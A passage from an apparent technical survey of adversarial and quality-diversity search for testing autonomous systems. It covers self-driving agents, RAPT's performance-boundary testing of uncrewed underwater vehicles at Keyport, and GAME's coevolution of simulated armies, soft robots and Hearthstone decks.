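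For the self-driving car, searching for diverse starting conditions did not make the failing conditions more varied, but the car's behavior in those failures was about twice as varied by this measure. The variety of the tracks evidently doesn't show how varied the driving errors are, which is a reason to compare responses directly, as EvoDriver does. But EvoDriver must simulate a driver before it can check whether the response is new, while INDAGO-Nexus can compare two parking lots without simulating either.

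Diversity did not help with the humanoid. Both tools usually found only one or two failures per run, which left little to diversify. The researchers also detected falls only from the robot's vertical movement, so forward and backward falls could easily look the same.

How the tool picks from the Pareto front matters as much as the extra goal. With the parking agent, picking the knee point gave a median of 7 distinct failures, but picking the likeliest failure gave only 3 or 4, fewer than INDAGO's 5. With the self-driving car, picking the likeliest failure did slightly better, with 6 distinct failures compared with 5 or 5.5. The car results do not support Bartlett and colleagues' conclusion that the knee point consistently gives greater diversity, though they varied so much between runs that a difference of half a failure means little.

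INDAGO-Nexus found its first failure sooner with all three agents, by 18 percent for parking, 36 percent for the humanoid and 67 percent for the self-driving car. The car figure may be unreliable because the researchers ran some of those experiments on another computer that turned out to be considerably faster. INDAGO's times were also almost identical across its 50 runs for each agent, which suggests that they depended more on a fixed time budget than on how hard it was to find a failure.

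### Does different mean dangerous or plausible?

EvoDriver's approach can find responses that are new but not dangerous. If the second driver makes the tested car slow down at 40 different places on a merge lane, novelty search finds 40 new responses and perhaps no fault. Comparing responses filters out maneuvers that don't affect the tested car, but it distinguishes a comfortable stop from a near miss only if the distance measure captures that difference.

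Novelty search can still find faults because many failures are unusual responses. If a car normally stays in its lane, leaving the lane is a new response, and the search will keep a driver that causes it. The undesirable behavior that Zilberman and colleagues report shows that this works at least sometimes. They answer the objection by arguing that an objective would have steered the search toward failures the developers already had in mind. That is a fair point, but the developers can still bias the search through their choice of which parts of the response to record and how to compare them. If the comparison covers only the car's path, for example, a warning signal that comes too late will not count as new.

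*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) recommends combining novelty search with an ordinary evolutionary search when the tester wants inputs that are both good and widely spread. Fierbeck's bachelor's thesis at the University of Passau (2019) compared novelty search with a multi-objective search for generating self-driving tests. The multi-objective search produced more effective tests, and the failures were distributed similarly under both methods. A bachelor's thesis is weak evidence, but it suggests that a search can aim for more than novelty without finding a narrower range of failures. The experiments with AST and INDAGO-Nexus added diversity to a search that already looked for failures. In both, this usually revealed more types of failure, but neither study ran a search for novelty alone.

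Genetic programming can evolve an implausible driver, such as one who stops on a highway for no reason, and realism does not raise the novelty score. Such a driver may still be worth testing. Corso and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect every driver to follow the RSS rules exactly, and Zilberman and colleagues want to expose the car to unexpected maneuvers by human drivers. But if the car fails only against a driver who behaves unlike anyone on a real road, an engineer may reasonably fix other problems first.

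AST penalizes unusual actions, but it still produced pedestrians who walk up to stopped cars, which shows how much the results depend on its model of what is usual. *EvoDrive* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a separate project despite the similar name, treats realism as a separate goal. It uses agents based on large language models to evolve traffic scenarios on a Pareto front, trading off how well a scenario exposes failures against how realistic it is. A tester can then decide how strange a driver may be after seeing what each step away from normal driving exposes, whereas with a single combined score the tester has to fix that balance before the search begins.

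## Choosing tests for uncrewed underwater vehicles on military ranges

The searches described so far could run thousands of tests because the tests were simulations. A military range also has to test the real vehicle, and it can do so only a few times. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to help United States test ranges choose those few tests. RAPT's aim is similar to that of quality-diversity search, in that it seeks a varied set of informative tests, but it doesn't use MAP-Elites or any other quality-diversity algorithm, and it doesn't look for the worst scenarios.

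Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, describe ranges that can run very few live tests while the vehicles' software keeps getting more complex. Mullins (2018), who led the work on RAPT's algorithms, explains in the dissertation *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* that experts usually write short missions by hand, each meant to test one behavior. Such missions can miss what happens when behaviors compete, as when a vehicle has to surface to fix its position but also avoid detection. Testers also hold back from difficult missions because they could lose the vehicle. Hickey and Vlahopoulos (2026), in *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, warn that scripted scenarios and physical trials of ground vehicles may also miss rare failures that need a precise combination of inputs.

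### Performance boundaries

RAPT searches for performance boundaries, which are regions where a small change in the scenario moves the vehicle from one performance mode to another. A performance mode is a distinct type of outcome, such as finishing the mission and coming back safely.

Mullins's simplest example has two parameters, the horizontal and vertical position of one obstacle on a map. The vehicle must travel to a goal and then to a recovery point. It can reach both, only the goal, only the recovery point, or neither, which makes four modes. If a tester simulates many obstacle positions and colors each by its mode, the boundaries between modes are the lines where the colors meet.

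Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, show two scenarios on either side of a boundary where the vehicle's behavior changes. The obstacle's vertical position is 0.84 in both, but its horizontal position is 0.80 in one and 0.79 in the other. In one scenario the vehicle collides. In the other it has room to avoid the obstacle, but it estimates that it lacks the fuel for the detour and abandons the goal. Testers can use the two runs together to locate the change in behavior. They learn much less from a mission that the vehicle is almost certain to complete or almost certain to fail.

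### How the tool finds them

Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version of the method in *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (2018).

1. Define. The tester lists the parameters to vary and their ranges, and decides how to score a mission.
2. Simulate. RAPT runs a batch of scenarios with the vehicle's software in a simulator. It treats the software as a black box and uses only what an outside observer could measure.
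3. Label. RAPT assigns each result to a performance mode. If the scores are yes or no, each combination of scores is a mode. If they are continuous, a clustering algorithm groups similar results.
4. Sample adaptively. RAPT chooses the next batch from regions where the outcome seems to change and returns to step 2, until the budget runs out.
5. Find the boundaries. A second clustering algorithm groups neighboring scenarios that share a mode. RAPT then matches scenarios with their nearest neighbors in other modes, and keeps the pairs that lie close together.

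In step 4, RAPT generates many random candidates and simulates those with the highest value of

$$M(x) = \sigma(x)^g \, d(x)^v .$$

Here $\sigma(x)$ measures how much the outcomes of the nearest simulated scenarios differ, $d(x)$ is the average distance to those scenarios, and $g$ and $v$ set the balance between the two. The second factor resembles the novelty score but compares the scenarios' parameters instead of the resulting behaviors. When outcomes are categories, $\sigma$ is the share of neighbor pairs whose outcomes differ.

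Suppose RAPT uses four neighbors and both exponents are 1. Candidate A has two successes and two failures around it at an average distance of 0.1. Four of the six pairs differ, so it scores 0.67 × 0.1 = 0.067. Candidate B has three successes and one failure at an average distance of 0.3, and scores 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. RAPT ranks B higher because it has already sampled densely around A. Candidate C has four successes around it and scores zero, however far away they are. RAPT can therefore miss a small pocket of failures if no early sample lands near it. For the later field tests, the developers set aside 30,000 of 150,000 simulations for a global search, which reduces this risk.

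Irrelevant parameters cause another difficulty because they make similar scenarios look far apart. RAPT estimates how strongly each parameter affects the outcome and shrinks the range of those with weak effects. When Mullins added up to ten irrelevant parameters to a mathematical test function, the share of samples near a boundary fell by about 15 percent with this scaling and by about 90 percent without it.

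### A million simulated missions

Mullins first compared sampling methods on functions whose boundaries he knew. On one with three parameters, the nearest-neighbor method needed 12,100 samples to cover 90 percent of the boundaries, compared with 26,200 for a Sobol sequence, which spreads samples evenly, and 21,300 for the 2017 version of RAPT, which fitted a statistical model called a Gaussian process. That version also refits its model after every batch, so with a fixed batch size its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of samples.

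The underwater scenario in the 2017 article had only six parameters, the coordinates of three square obstacles. The scenario in Mullins's main study had 18, and test engineers at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center Division Keyport helped design it. The vehicle had to visit three survey areas in a set order, surface in a transmission area during a time window, and return to a recovery point. It also had to avoid obstacles and a no-go area. The search varied the positions of the obstacles, the no-go area and the transmission area, the time window, the order of the surveys and the starting time. The starting time mattered because the tidal current could reach 3 meters per second, as fast as the vehicle.

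Mullins submitted a million simulations for each of two methods, RAPT's adaptive search and a Sobol sequence, and about 850,000 to 880,000 of each were valid. Scoring mission and safety as yes or no gave four modes and six kinds of boundary between them. Compared with the Sobol sequence, RAPT put 20 percent fewer samples on the most common boundary and at least 50 percent more on each of the others. RAPT's boundary pairs were also 4 to 8 percent closer together, but the more even spread of samples matters more to a tester who wants variety. The true boundaries of this system are unknown, so the study can't show how many of them either method missed. With one data set per method, it also can't show how much the figures would vary.

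In one pair of scenarios, the vehicle follows the same path until it meets a barrier, which it gets around in one scenario but not the other. Developers can study which approach angles cause trouble, and range operators can avoid missions in which the vehicle might be lost.

In both scenarios of the second pair, the vehicle fails to get past the barriers and heads for the transmission area. In one, a shorter transmission window makes it leave earlier, so it wastes less fuel at the barriers and completes its surveys. The shorter window also leads it to break a safety rule. On the way home, it gets stuck between the barriers and the no-go area, and as its fuel runs down, its safety rules send it through the no-go area.

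APL wrote the vehicle's software and made its decisions imperfect so that all four modes would occur. Mullins also notes that the navigation method was already well known for getting stuck. The study therefore shows that RAPT can expose the consequences of a known weakness, which is easier than finding an unknown fault in a supplier's software.

With 18 parameters, even a close pair can differ in many ways. By Mullins's conversion, a distance of 0.01 could mean shifting the start time by 27 minutes or moving a small obstacle 457 meters. RAPT's estimates of each parameter's influence help an engineer work out which difference mattered.

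### Changed outcomes without changed decisions

Real currents and sensors are noisy, so the same scenario can end differently each time. To study this, the developers simulated each of 40,000 five-parameter scenarios ten times. Errors in the vehicle's estimate of its position often made it clip a no-go area in one run and miss it in the next, although it followed nearly the same path. RAPT marks these cases as boundaries, but testers learn little from them about the vehicle's decisions.

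In one more informative scenario, the vehicle returned safely about half the time and hit an obstacle on the way back the other half, because small errors changed when it decided to turn home. This scenario stood out by the vehicle's closest distance to the survey area, but not by the yes-or-no score. If a vehicle must come within 50 meters, for example, a change from 48 to 52 meters turns success into failure even though the plan is the same. A jump from 60 to 900 meters is a failure either way, but the distance shows that the vehicle turned back.

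Mullins and his team arranged the scores in a tree, with mission and safety success at the top and measurements such as distances further down. RAPT could then find boundaries for any of 66 measurements. Finding them took about 20 seconds on 863,000 simulations, compared with about two hours for the original clustering method. The adaptive search still concentrated on changes in the top scores, so it sampled the boundaries for measurements further down sparsely. Mullins and colleagues found in 2019 that the boundaries based on measurements stayed stable as the position error grew, while those based on yes-or-no scores spread until they covered the whole test space.

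### Five pairs in the water

From November 14 to 17, 2017, the team repeated some of the simulated tests at Keyport with an Iver2, a torpedo-shaped vehicle about 1.5 meters long. They had to reduce the size of the mission so that each test took less than 30 minutes. They also replaced the obstacles with no-go areas that a simulated sonar "detected", since they couldn't put large obstacles in the water and the vehicle had no sonar that could detect them. The vehicle ran APL's own software, not that of a military system under evaluation.

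While preparing for the in-water tests, the engineers found that the three small obstacles had rarely changed the vehicle's behavior, so they removed the obstacles and added the starting battery charge as a parameter. In the new simulations, the vehicle nearly always completed its mission if it started with more than 16 percent charge, unless the transmission window closed too early.

The range allowed 24 runs. The team chose five boundary pairs, or ten scenarios, and planned to run each twice and keep the other four runs in reserve. They also simulated about 2,000 slight variations of each scenario. Most of the scenarios turned out to be closer to a boundary than the team had thought, and some lay near other boundaries that the first search had missed.

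| Pair | Expected difference between the two scenarios | Result in the water |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the vehicle enters a no-go area near a waypoint | Matched the simulation |
| 2 | Whether it gives up on a waypoint near a no-go area | The expected difference appeared, but the rest of the route differed |
| 3 | Whether it leaves the surveys early to transmit | It left earlier than predicted, and the team had to change the transmission windows |
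| 4 | Whether it resumes the surveys after transmitting | The team had to lower one starting charge, and the vehicle then went home earlier than predicted |
| 5 | Whether it transmits before the surveys and saves enough energy to finish | Matched, with one run per scenario because of bad weather |

The tide data had almost no relation to the real currents. The vehicle's speed was also wrong in the simulation, although Mullins contradicts himself on whether the real vehicle was faster or slower than predicted. He calls the combined effect execution bias because it shifts all the boundaries in the same direction. He suggests that future software should estimate the shift during the tests and correct for it.

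Mullins concludes that the tests validated the boundaries on real hardware. Pairs 1, 2 and 5 support that conclusion, but pairs 3 and 4 support only the weaker claim that a boundary existed somewhere nearby, because the team moved the scenarios apart to make the difference appear. The selection also favored success, because the team chose boundaries that seemed easy to reproduce and left out some software faults that occurred only at random. Still, unlike in the demonstrations with robot arms, the team predicted a success and a nearby failure, or two different decisions, and checked both sides. The trials included no tests that experts had designed by hand, so they don't show whether RAPT's pairs revealed more than the range's usual missions would have.

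### What became of the tool

In 2018, Mullins wrote that APL had installed the software at Keyport and that the range would use it to design more tests. The 2019 article describes research still in progress, with experts deciding what a vehicle must achieve and how to measure it. An undated article by UST Media, a trade publisher, gives RAPT as an example of test tools "already available and in use". The phrase doesn't show which ranges used RAPT or for which vehicles.

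An undated press release from Johns Hopkins APL describes another tool under development, the Performance Analysis Toolset, which measures how well uncrewed surface vessels follow the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. The toolset addresses scoring, which the 2019 article left to experts, but only for surface vessels and one set of rules.

### The edge of failure or the worst of each kind

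Boundary search returns pairs of similar scenarios with different outcomes, while QD returns the worst scenario it can find of each kind. Suppose an underwater vehicle must pass between two no-go areas, and the tester varies the width of the gap, the current, the approach angle and the battery charge.

Boundary search might find that, in a current of half a meter per second, the simulated vehicle gets through a 42-meter gap but enters a no-go area when the gap is 40 meters. A test director with two runs left would want to use them on this pair. If the real vehicle also passes at 42 meters and fails at 40, the simulator's limit becomes much more credible. If it passes at both or fails at both, the real limit is elsewhere.

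For QD, the tester could use the gap and the current as descriptors and the distance the vehicle strays into a no-go area as the objective. One cell might hold a run in which the vehicle approaches at a bad angle, turns the wrong way and goes 300 meters into the area. A safety officer deciding how much water to clear of other boats needs this result. The boundary pair would be misleading, because the vehicle strays only a few meters there. The archive is less useful to the test director, because it keeps the worst run in each cell and discards the successful run next to it.

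Mullins objects that searches for failures usually refine a single failure and need an objective designed for the particular mission. QD finds varied failures but still needs such an objective. RAPT doesn't need one, but the variety of its results depends on how the tester scores missions, because two faults that produce the same mode can look alike. RAPT also needs outcomes that differ, so if a vehicle fails everywhere in the tested range, it has no boundary between success and failure to report. QD can still separate mild failures from severe ones in that case.

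### How adversarial is the adversary?

The 2017 article's diagram of RAPT lists an adversary among the things a tester can describe. In the published underwater experiments, however, the search varied obstacles, no-go areas, time windows, the starting time and the battery charge. RAPT can learn from one batch of missions to set up harder choices in the next, but during a mission nothing in the water pursues the vehicle or changes its plan to stop it.

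A tester could add a patrol boat and let RAPT vary the boat's starting position, its speed and the distance at which it gives chase. The boat would then react, but only as the tester had programmed it to. RAPT would also favor boats that only just catch the vehicle or only just miss it. A boat that catches the vehicle under all conditions lies far from any boundary, so the search would run few tests with it even though it is the most dangerous opponent.

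## Two armies evolved against each other in a battle simulation

A patrol boat that a tester programs by hand can use only the tactics the tester thought of. Evolving the boat's program, as EvoDriver does with a second driver, removes that limit, but the search still adapts the boat to one particular vehicle. Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites (GAME) coevolves the two sides, meaning that it evolves each against recent solutions from the other. In *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025) used it mainly to evolve two simulated armies.

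Three of the seven researchers work at the IT University of Copenhagen. The other four work at armasuisse Science and Technology, the research arm of Switzerland's defense procurement office, which funded the project. They presented a first version at an artificial-life conference in Kyoto in 2025 and published an extended version in *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation* in 2026. The project aims to map the strategies open to both armies rather than to test either one.

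### What a fixed opponent hides

Suppose the guard robot from the earlier example always turns left when it loses sight of an intruder. A search against this guard will fill its archive with intruders that pass on the right. Once the engineers correct the habit, many of these intruders will fail, and the archive will be little help in testing the repaired guard. On their project page, Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2026) call this overfitting and list two more drawbacks of keeping one side fixed. The experimenter must already have a good opponent, since even a poor intruder gets past a guard that hardly moves. An opponent that never changes also can't take part in an arms race, in which each side's improvement forces the other to improve.

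If the guard is finished and about to go into service, overfitting to it is partly desirable, because the tester wants to find that particular guard's faults. One-sided search therefore suited the robot arms and TiZero. Coevolution is more useful while the design can still change, or when the tester expects an enemy to adapt.

GAME evolves one side at a time and keeps the other fixed, because changing both at once makes scores and behavior hard to interpret. An intruder that gains 6 meters may be good, or it may have met a bad guard, and bad guards are easier to generate than good ones. Behavior also depends on the opponent. For example, a defensive army may stand still if the enemy never comes close.

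Earlier methods coevolved particular kinds of opponents. POET, an algorithm from 2019, evolves obstacle courses together with two-legged walkers, and produced some walkers that direct training on the final course could not. Other researchers coevolved Python programs for the two cars in a chase. Anne and colleagues wanted a method for any contest between two sides. Self-play, which produced TiZero, also improves both sides, but it is meant to produce one strong player instead of a varied collection.

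Some mathematical results support coevolution, though on problems far simpler than a battle. *Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution* proves that, on one artificial benchmark, a coevolutionary algorithm gets close to the best solution in a manageable number of steps, while the same kind of algorithm without coevolution does not. *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) proves that a coevolutionary algorithm very probably finds an optimal strategy for a simple mathematical game.

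### How the two sides take turns

With the settings for the battle game, GAME works as follows.

1. Start. Generate 100 random Blue armies, which serve as the first fixed opponents.
2. Divide. Create a separate archive for each fixed opponent, with up to 25 cells.
3. Evolve. Pick a fixed opponent at random, make a new Red army from elites in any of the archives, and simulate the battle. Place the new army in that opponent's archive if it earns a cell. Repeat until 100,000 battles are complete.
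4. Select. Pool the Red elites from all the archives, up to 2,500 of them, and group them into 100 clusters by behavior. The fittest army in each cluster becomes a fixed opponent.
5. Bootstrap. Hold a tournament between these 100 Red armies and the 100 Blue armies they evolved against. Use the 10,000 results to give the next Blue archives their first elites.
6. Swap. Return to step 2 and evolve Blue against the fixed Red armies.

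A run lasts 20 generations, ten for each side. Each fixed opponent gets about 1,000 battles per generation, or 40 per cell.

The separate archives matter because some opponents are easier to beat than others. Suppose guard A is fast but loses track of slow, winding intruders, guard B tracks well but is slow, and guard C hardly moves. Every kind of intruder would score best against C, so a shared archive would fill up with wins over C. With an archive for each guard, the search also keeps the winding intruder that beats A and the sprinter that beats B. The search can still use intruders from one archive to improve another, because an intruder that did well against A can be the parent of one that faces B.

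The clustering in step 4 uses k-means, which places 100 centers among the behaviors, then repeatedly assigns each elite to its nearest center and moves each center to the middle of its group. The selection does not account for which opponent an elite faced, so an army can win its cluster because its opponent was weak. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) later replaced this step with better ones.

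### An archive that grows to fit the behavior

MAP-Elites needs a preset range for each descriptor, but GAME needs only a maximum number of cells. Each cell has a center, and a behavior belongs to the cell with the nearest center. Until the maximum is reached, every new behavior becomes the center of a new cell. After that, a new behavior becomes a center only if its distance to every existing center is greater than the distance between the two closest centers, and it then replaces one of those two.

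For example, with a single descriptor, three cells might have centers at 2, 3 and 9. A new army has a behavior of 6. Its nearest center is 3 units away, while the two closest centers are only 1 unit apart, so 6 becomes a center. The algorithm then removes 3 rather than 2, because 3 is closer to the other old center, 9. The centers are now 2, 6 and 9, and the closest two are 3 units apart. If the next army has a behavior of 5, it is only 1 unit from the center at 6, so it can't start a new cell and has to beat the elite of the cell around 6 instead.

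Moving the centers also moves the boundaries, which can remove a good solution from the archive. Suppose the elite of the cell around 9 had a behavior of 7.4. After the change, 7.4 is closer to 6 than to 9, so the elite is in the wrong cell. The algorithm discards it and restores the army that founded the cell, even if that army is weaker. Anne and colleagues tried more careful bookkeeping but found no significant improvement on most problems.

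The alternative is to spread a fixed number of cells evenly over all possible descriptor values. In the wrestling experiment described below, a version of GAME with such fixed cells filled only 4.6 of 20 cells on average, because most covered behavior that never occurred. Its coverage was 30.8 percent, compared with 38.8 percent for the growing archive. Fewer or better-placed cells might have narrowed the gap, but the tester would have had to find the right setting first.

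### Descriptors taken from video

GAME can obtain its descriptors from a video of the contest. It takes five evenly spaced frames and feeds each to CLIP, a neural network that converts an image into a list of 512 numbers, so that images with similar content tend to get similar lists. Together, the five lists make a descriptor of 2,560 numbers. The distance between two descriptors is

$$\mathrm{dist}(b,b') = 1 - \frac{b \cdot b'}{\lVert b\rVert\,\lVert b'\rVert}.$$

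Cosine distance depends only on the directions in which two lists of numbers point, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) are at distance 0, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) are at distance 0.04. A grid could not handle 2,560 descriptors, but the growing archive can because it only compares distances.

With video descriptors, the tester doesn't have to choose what to measure, which is hard with hundreds of units on a map. But the numbers have no plain meaning, as in the robot-scene study by Zhao and colleagues, so a tester can't look up "attacks from the left" and has to watch the videos. CLIP also captures only what is visible, so two armies that look alike on screen count as similar even if they follow different rules.

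The resulting choice of opponents is not very stable. Anne and colleagues repeated the selection step on an archive of 1,000 wrestling robots, using between 1 and 50 frames per video. With five or more frames, only about 40 percent of the 50 selected robots matched the original selection. They attribute the mismatch mostly to randomness in k-means. The match was still significantly better than with random descriptors, so the videos carry useful information.

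### One behavior tree for 160 units

The battle game, Parabellum, comes from an earlier project, *Harnessing Language for Coordination* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2024), which studied whether one person could direct up to 2,000 units by giving instructions to a language model. The model assigned each unit one of five handwritten behavior trees, whereas GAME evolves the trees.

Each army has 160 units, 32 of each of five types:

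- Spearmen are slow and tough and fight at close range.
- Archers have little health but a long range.
- Cavalry are fast, with medium health, and fight at close range.
- Healers restore the health of nearby allies.
- Grenadiers do damage over an area, which hurts friend and foe alike.

The map is 100 meters wide, and a unit can see only 15 meters. The armies begin out of each other's sight and fight for up to 100 time steps. An army's fitness is the health the enemy's units have lost. Its own losses do not count directly, so an army that destroys the enemy scores the same whether it loses every unit or takes no damage.

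All 160 units on a side share one behavior tree, built from the same sequences and fallbacks as EvoDriver's drivers. The tree can give units different roles because it can check a unit's type, such as healer, archer or spearman. A simple tree might be a fallback with three branches: if this unit is a healer, heal the weakest ally in reach; otherwise attack a random enemy in reach; otherwise go to the target position. Any unit can also mark a position on the map for the whole army to head for, which allows a little coordination.

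To create a new tree, GAME deletes a branch (35 percent of the time), copies a branch from another tree (30 percent) or adds a random node (21 percent). The remaining 14 percent of the time, it replaces a node or changes a setting, such as whether to attack the closest or the weakest enemy. The trees can have up to 100 leaves.

### What each part of the algorithm contributes

Anne and colleagues compared six versions of GAME. They ran each version three times, for 20 generations each time, for a total of 36 million battles. After each run, they had 1,000 Red elites from all ten Red generations fight 1,000 Blue elites, which added a million battles.

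To measure coverage, they compressed the descriptors of these battles to two numbers and divided the resulting space into a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Their QD-score is the average fitness over the grid instead of the usual sum, so it isn't comparable with the QD-scores from the robot-arm studies. They attribute low scores to poor coverage, which implies that empty cells count as zero. In that case, if 30 percent of the cells held elites with an average fitness of 0.8, the score would be 0.24.

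Fitness can also be high because the enemy was bad. The researchers therefore took the ten best armies per side from each run and compared them by Elo rating, the system that chess players use. A player who beats strong opponents gains more points than one who beats weak opponents. The difference between two ratings predicts the result, with

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

as the expected score of player A, where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. A lead of 200 points predicts a score of 76 percent. However, Elo puts all players on a single scale. In Parabellum, archers tend to beat spearmen, spearmen beat cavalry, and cavalry beat archers. Three armies that beat each other in a circle like this would get equal ratings, although each has an opponent it nearly always defeats.

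| Version | What is different | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | Maximizes damage to the enemy | Significantly stronger armies than any other version, with the most complex behavior |
| Smaller trees | Prefers smaller trees among armies of equal fitness | Similar coverage, weaker armies |
| No bootstrap | As above, but each generation starts from scratch | About 90 percent new solutions in every generation |
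| Two handmade descriptors | Uses the army's remaining health and the length of the battle instead of video | Much lower coverage, but strong armies |
| Quality only | Keeps one army per fixed opponent | Much lower coverage |
| Diversity only | Ignores fitness | Slightly the highest coverage, and a QD-score only slightly below the best |

Searching only for diversity worked surprisingly well, as novelty search did in the maze. It produced armies nearly as varied and nearly as high-scoring as those from the version that maximized fitness, and Anne and colleagues conclude that diversity alone is already a powerful optimizer. But the armies from the fitness-maximizing version had significantly higher Elo ratings, so a tester who wants the most dangerous opponents still needs an objective.

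The researchers had hoped that preferring smaller trees would produce ones that were easier to read and just as good, but the preference did harm. A branch that never runs has no effect on fitness, so this version removes it, even though a later change elsewhere in the tree might have made it useful. In the fitness-only version, such branches survive and can become part of a stronger strategy.

Bootstrapping speeds up the search but produces fewer new trees. Anne and colleagues count a tree as new if it ranks its opponents in an order that no earlier tree produced. With bootstrapping, about 80 percent of the selected trees were new in the second and third generations and about 60 percent at the end. Without it, the share stayed near 90 percent, but the search achieved neither the best diversity nor the best quality. Many of the new trees may differ only slightly from old ones, because a ranking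 changes when just two opponents swap places.

The comparison with handmade descriptors is somewhat unfair, because the researchers measured coverage with the same video descriptors that the other versions used in their search. The version with handmade descriptors searched for variety in remaining health and battle length instead, so it would be expected to do worse on that measure. It still produced strong armies, perhaps because its descriptors are closely tied to winning.

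In all three replications of the version that prefers smaller trees, units evolved to attack either a random enemy in reach or the farthest one. Choosing targets at random keeps ten archers from wasting most of their arrows on the same nearly dead spearman. Choosing distant targets keeps a grenadier's own side out of the blast. Both tactics make sense under this game's rules, but a different blast radius could reverse the preference for distant targets.

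### An arms race in one run of three

The clearest sign of an arms race came from the fitness-only version. In one replication, a rule to attack the weakest enemy archer spread among the Red elites, and a rule to heal archers spread among the Blue elites. Anne and colleagues interpret the healing as a response to the attacks.

This did not happen in the other two replications. The two shares could also have risen together by coincidence, since the trees changed in many other ways at the same time. Letting the late Red armies fight early and late Blue armies, with and without the healing rule, would test whether the rule protects the archers. Even if it does, one run can't show how often such races develop.

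Chance also affects individual battles in Parabellum. To make comparisons fair, the researchers used the same random seed, the number that determines all the chance events, for every battle. An army could therefore owe its place in the archive to luck that repeats whenever the battle is rerun. To check this, they reran tournaments with a new seed. In the card game described below, the Elo rankings hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.987 between the old and new order. Scores shifted more in Parabellum, because each depends on a single battle, while the card-game scores average 50 games. It would be safer to replay the strongest Parabellum armies under several seeds before relying on any one of them.

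### Broader or stronger: wrestling robots and card decks

Two further experiments compared GAME directly with one-sided search. In the first, two soft robots, each built from a five-by-five grid of blocks, compete for the center of an arena. Some blocks expand and contract in a fixed rhythm, and the search determines which type of block goes where. The robots have no sensors and can't react to each other. A robot's fitness is the share of time it spends closer to the center than its opponent.

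The one-sided search used the same total number of simulations but kept one set of random opponents. Its median coverage over three replications was 42.5 percent, compared with 38.8 percent for GAME and 26.0 percent for random designs. But GAME's best robots were faster and had significantly higher Elo ratings.

GAME covered less because it empties its archives after every generation and spends part of each generation finding similar behaviors again. The one-sided search keeps its archives, but its opponents are too easy. If both robots start equally far from the center and the opponent moves at 1 centimeter per second, a robot that moves at 2 centimeters per second leads all the way and gets a perfect score, so one that moves at 10 can't score higher. Once the opponents reach 5 centimeters per second, only the faster robot wins. Rewarding speed directly would also work, but the experimenter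 would have to know that speed matters.

Anne and colleagues sorted the elites of one run into five body types per side and found that every type had already appeared in the first generation. Over later generations, most types improved and one Blue type died out.

The second experiment evolved 30-card decks for Hearthstone, with a simple program playing the cards. The descriptors were the average mana cost of a deck's cards and how much that cost varies between cards. Fitness was the difference in life at the end of a game, up to 30 points, averaged over 50 games. The one-sided search ran plain MAP-Elites against the other side's starting deck. Both methods had 40,000 evaluations per side and 1,000 cells. The experiment made ten comparisons, one for each side in five pairs of character classes.

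| | GAME | One-sided search |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 27–38% | 62–72% |
| QD-score against the starting deck (average) | 3.4–8.2 | 6.2–16.4 |
| Best deck's score against the starting deck | 21.8–27.6 | 22.6–28.2 |
| Decks from the two methods against each other | Significantly better in 7 of 10 | Significantly better in none |

GAME covers about half as much because it divides the 1,000 cells among 50 opponents, which leaves 20 for each. Each archive is filled without reference to the others, so many of them store similar decks. The one-sided MAP-Elites search has only two descriptors, so its 1,000 cells can fill much of the reachable space. This gap in coverage accounts for almost all of the difference in QD-score. In the first comparison, GAME scored 6.3 with 33.8 percent coverage, and the one-sided search scored 12.5 with 66.0 percent. If empty cells count as zero, filled cells average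 18.6 points for GAME and 18.9 for the one-sided search.

GAME's decks did better in the tournament because they had evolved against many different decks, while the others had faced only one. They were also nearly as good as the others against the starting deck, which GAME had not searched against. Across the ten comparisons, the best scores differed by at most 1.5 points, and GAME's was higher in three.

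For a tester with one finished system, these results favor one-sided search, which found about twice as many kinds of deck at a similar level. GAME is the better choice if the adversaries should remain dangerous after the system changes. As the wrestling experiment shows, one-sided search against a weak fixed opponent can fill an archive with adversaries that would not challenge any other opponent.

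The evidence for the difference in coverage is much stronger in the card game than in wrestling. In wrestling, the ranges of the two methods over three replications overlap slightly, at 35.5 to 40.8 percent for GAME and 39.6 to 43.0 percent for one-sided search. The two-dimensional map of wrestling behaviors also keeps only about 20 percent of the variation in the video descriptors. The card-game comparison is weakened by the program that plays the cards, which is greedy and ignores combinations. As a result, at least 26 of the 30 cards in every deck that GAME evolved were minions, cards that put a fighter on the table. A better player might favor quite different decks.

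### From a toy battle to military use

Swiss interest in this research predates GAME. In *Play today, win tomorrow* (2023), armasuisse explains that people can play only a few war games, that no two are alike, and that the outcome depends on the players' skill. Computer players could repeat a game often enough to produce statistics. armasuisse hoped to use them to find new tactics, work out requirements for equipment it might buy, and give trainees an opponent to practice against. Its first experiments, however, used a board game that it considered too abstract to apply directly to realistic scenarios. In a more realistic air-defense simulation, a learning program handled simple scenarios satisfactorily but not harder ones.

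Parabellum is on the abstract side of this divide, and the GAME experiments did not test a real military system or a model of one. For its own tactical simulations, armasuisse mainly uses OPTIMA, which it developed in-house. armasuisse's *Competence Centre Artificial Intelligence and Simulation AISI* (2026) lists projects on drone defense and on simulating drone swarms for planning and training, but not GAME. According to Ballerstedt (2026), in *The Competence Centre Artificial Intelligence and Simulation*, the center deals mainly with technology between a laboratory test and a prototype in its intended environment.

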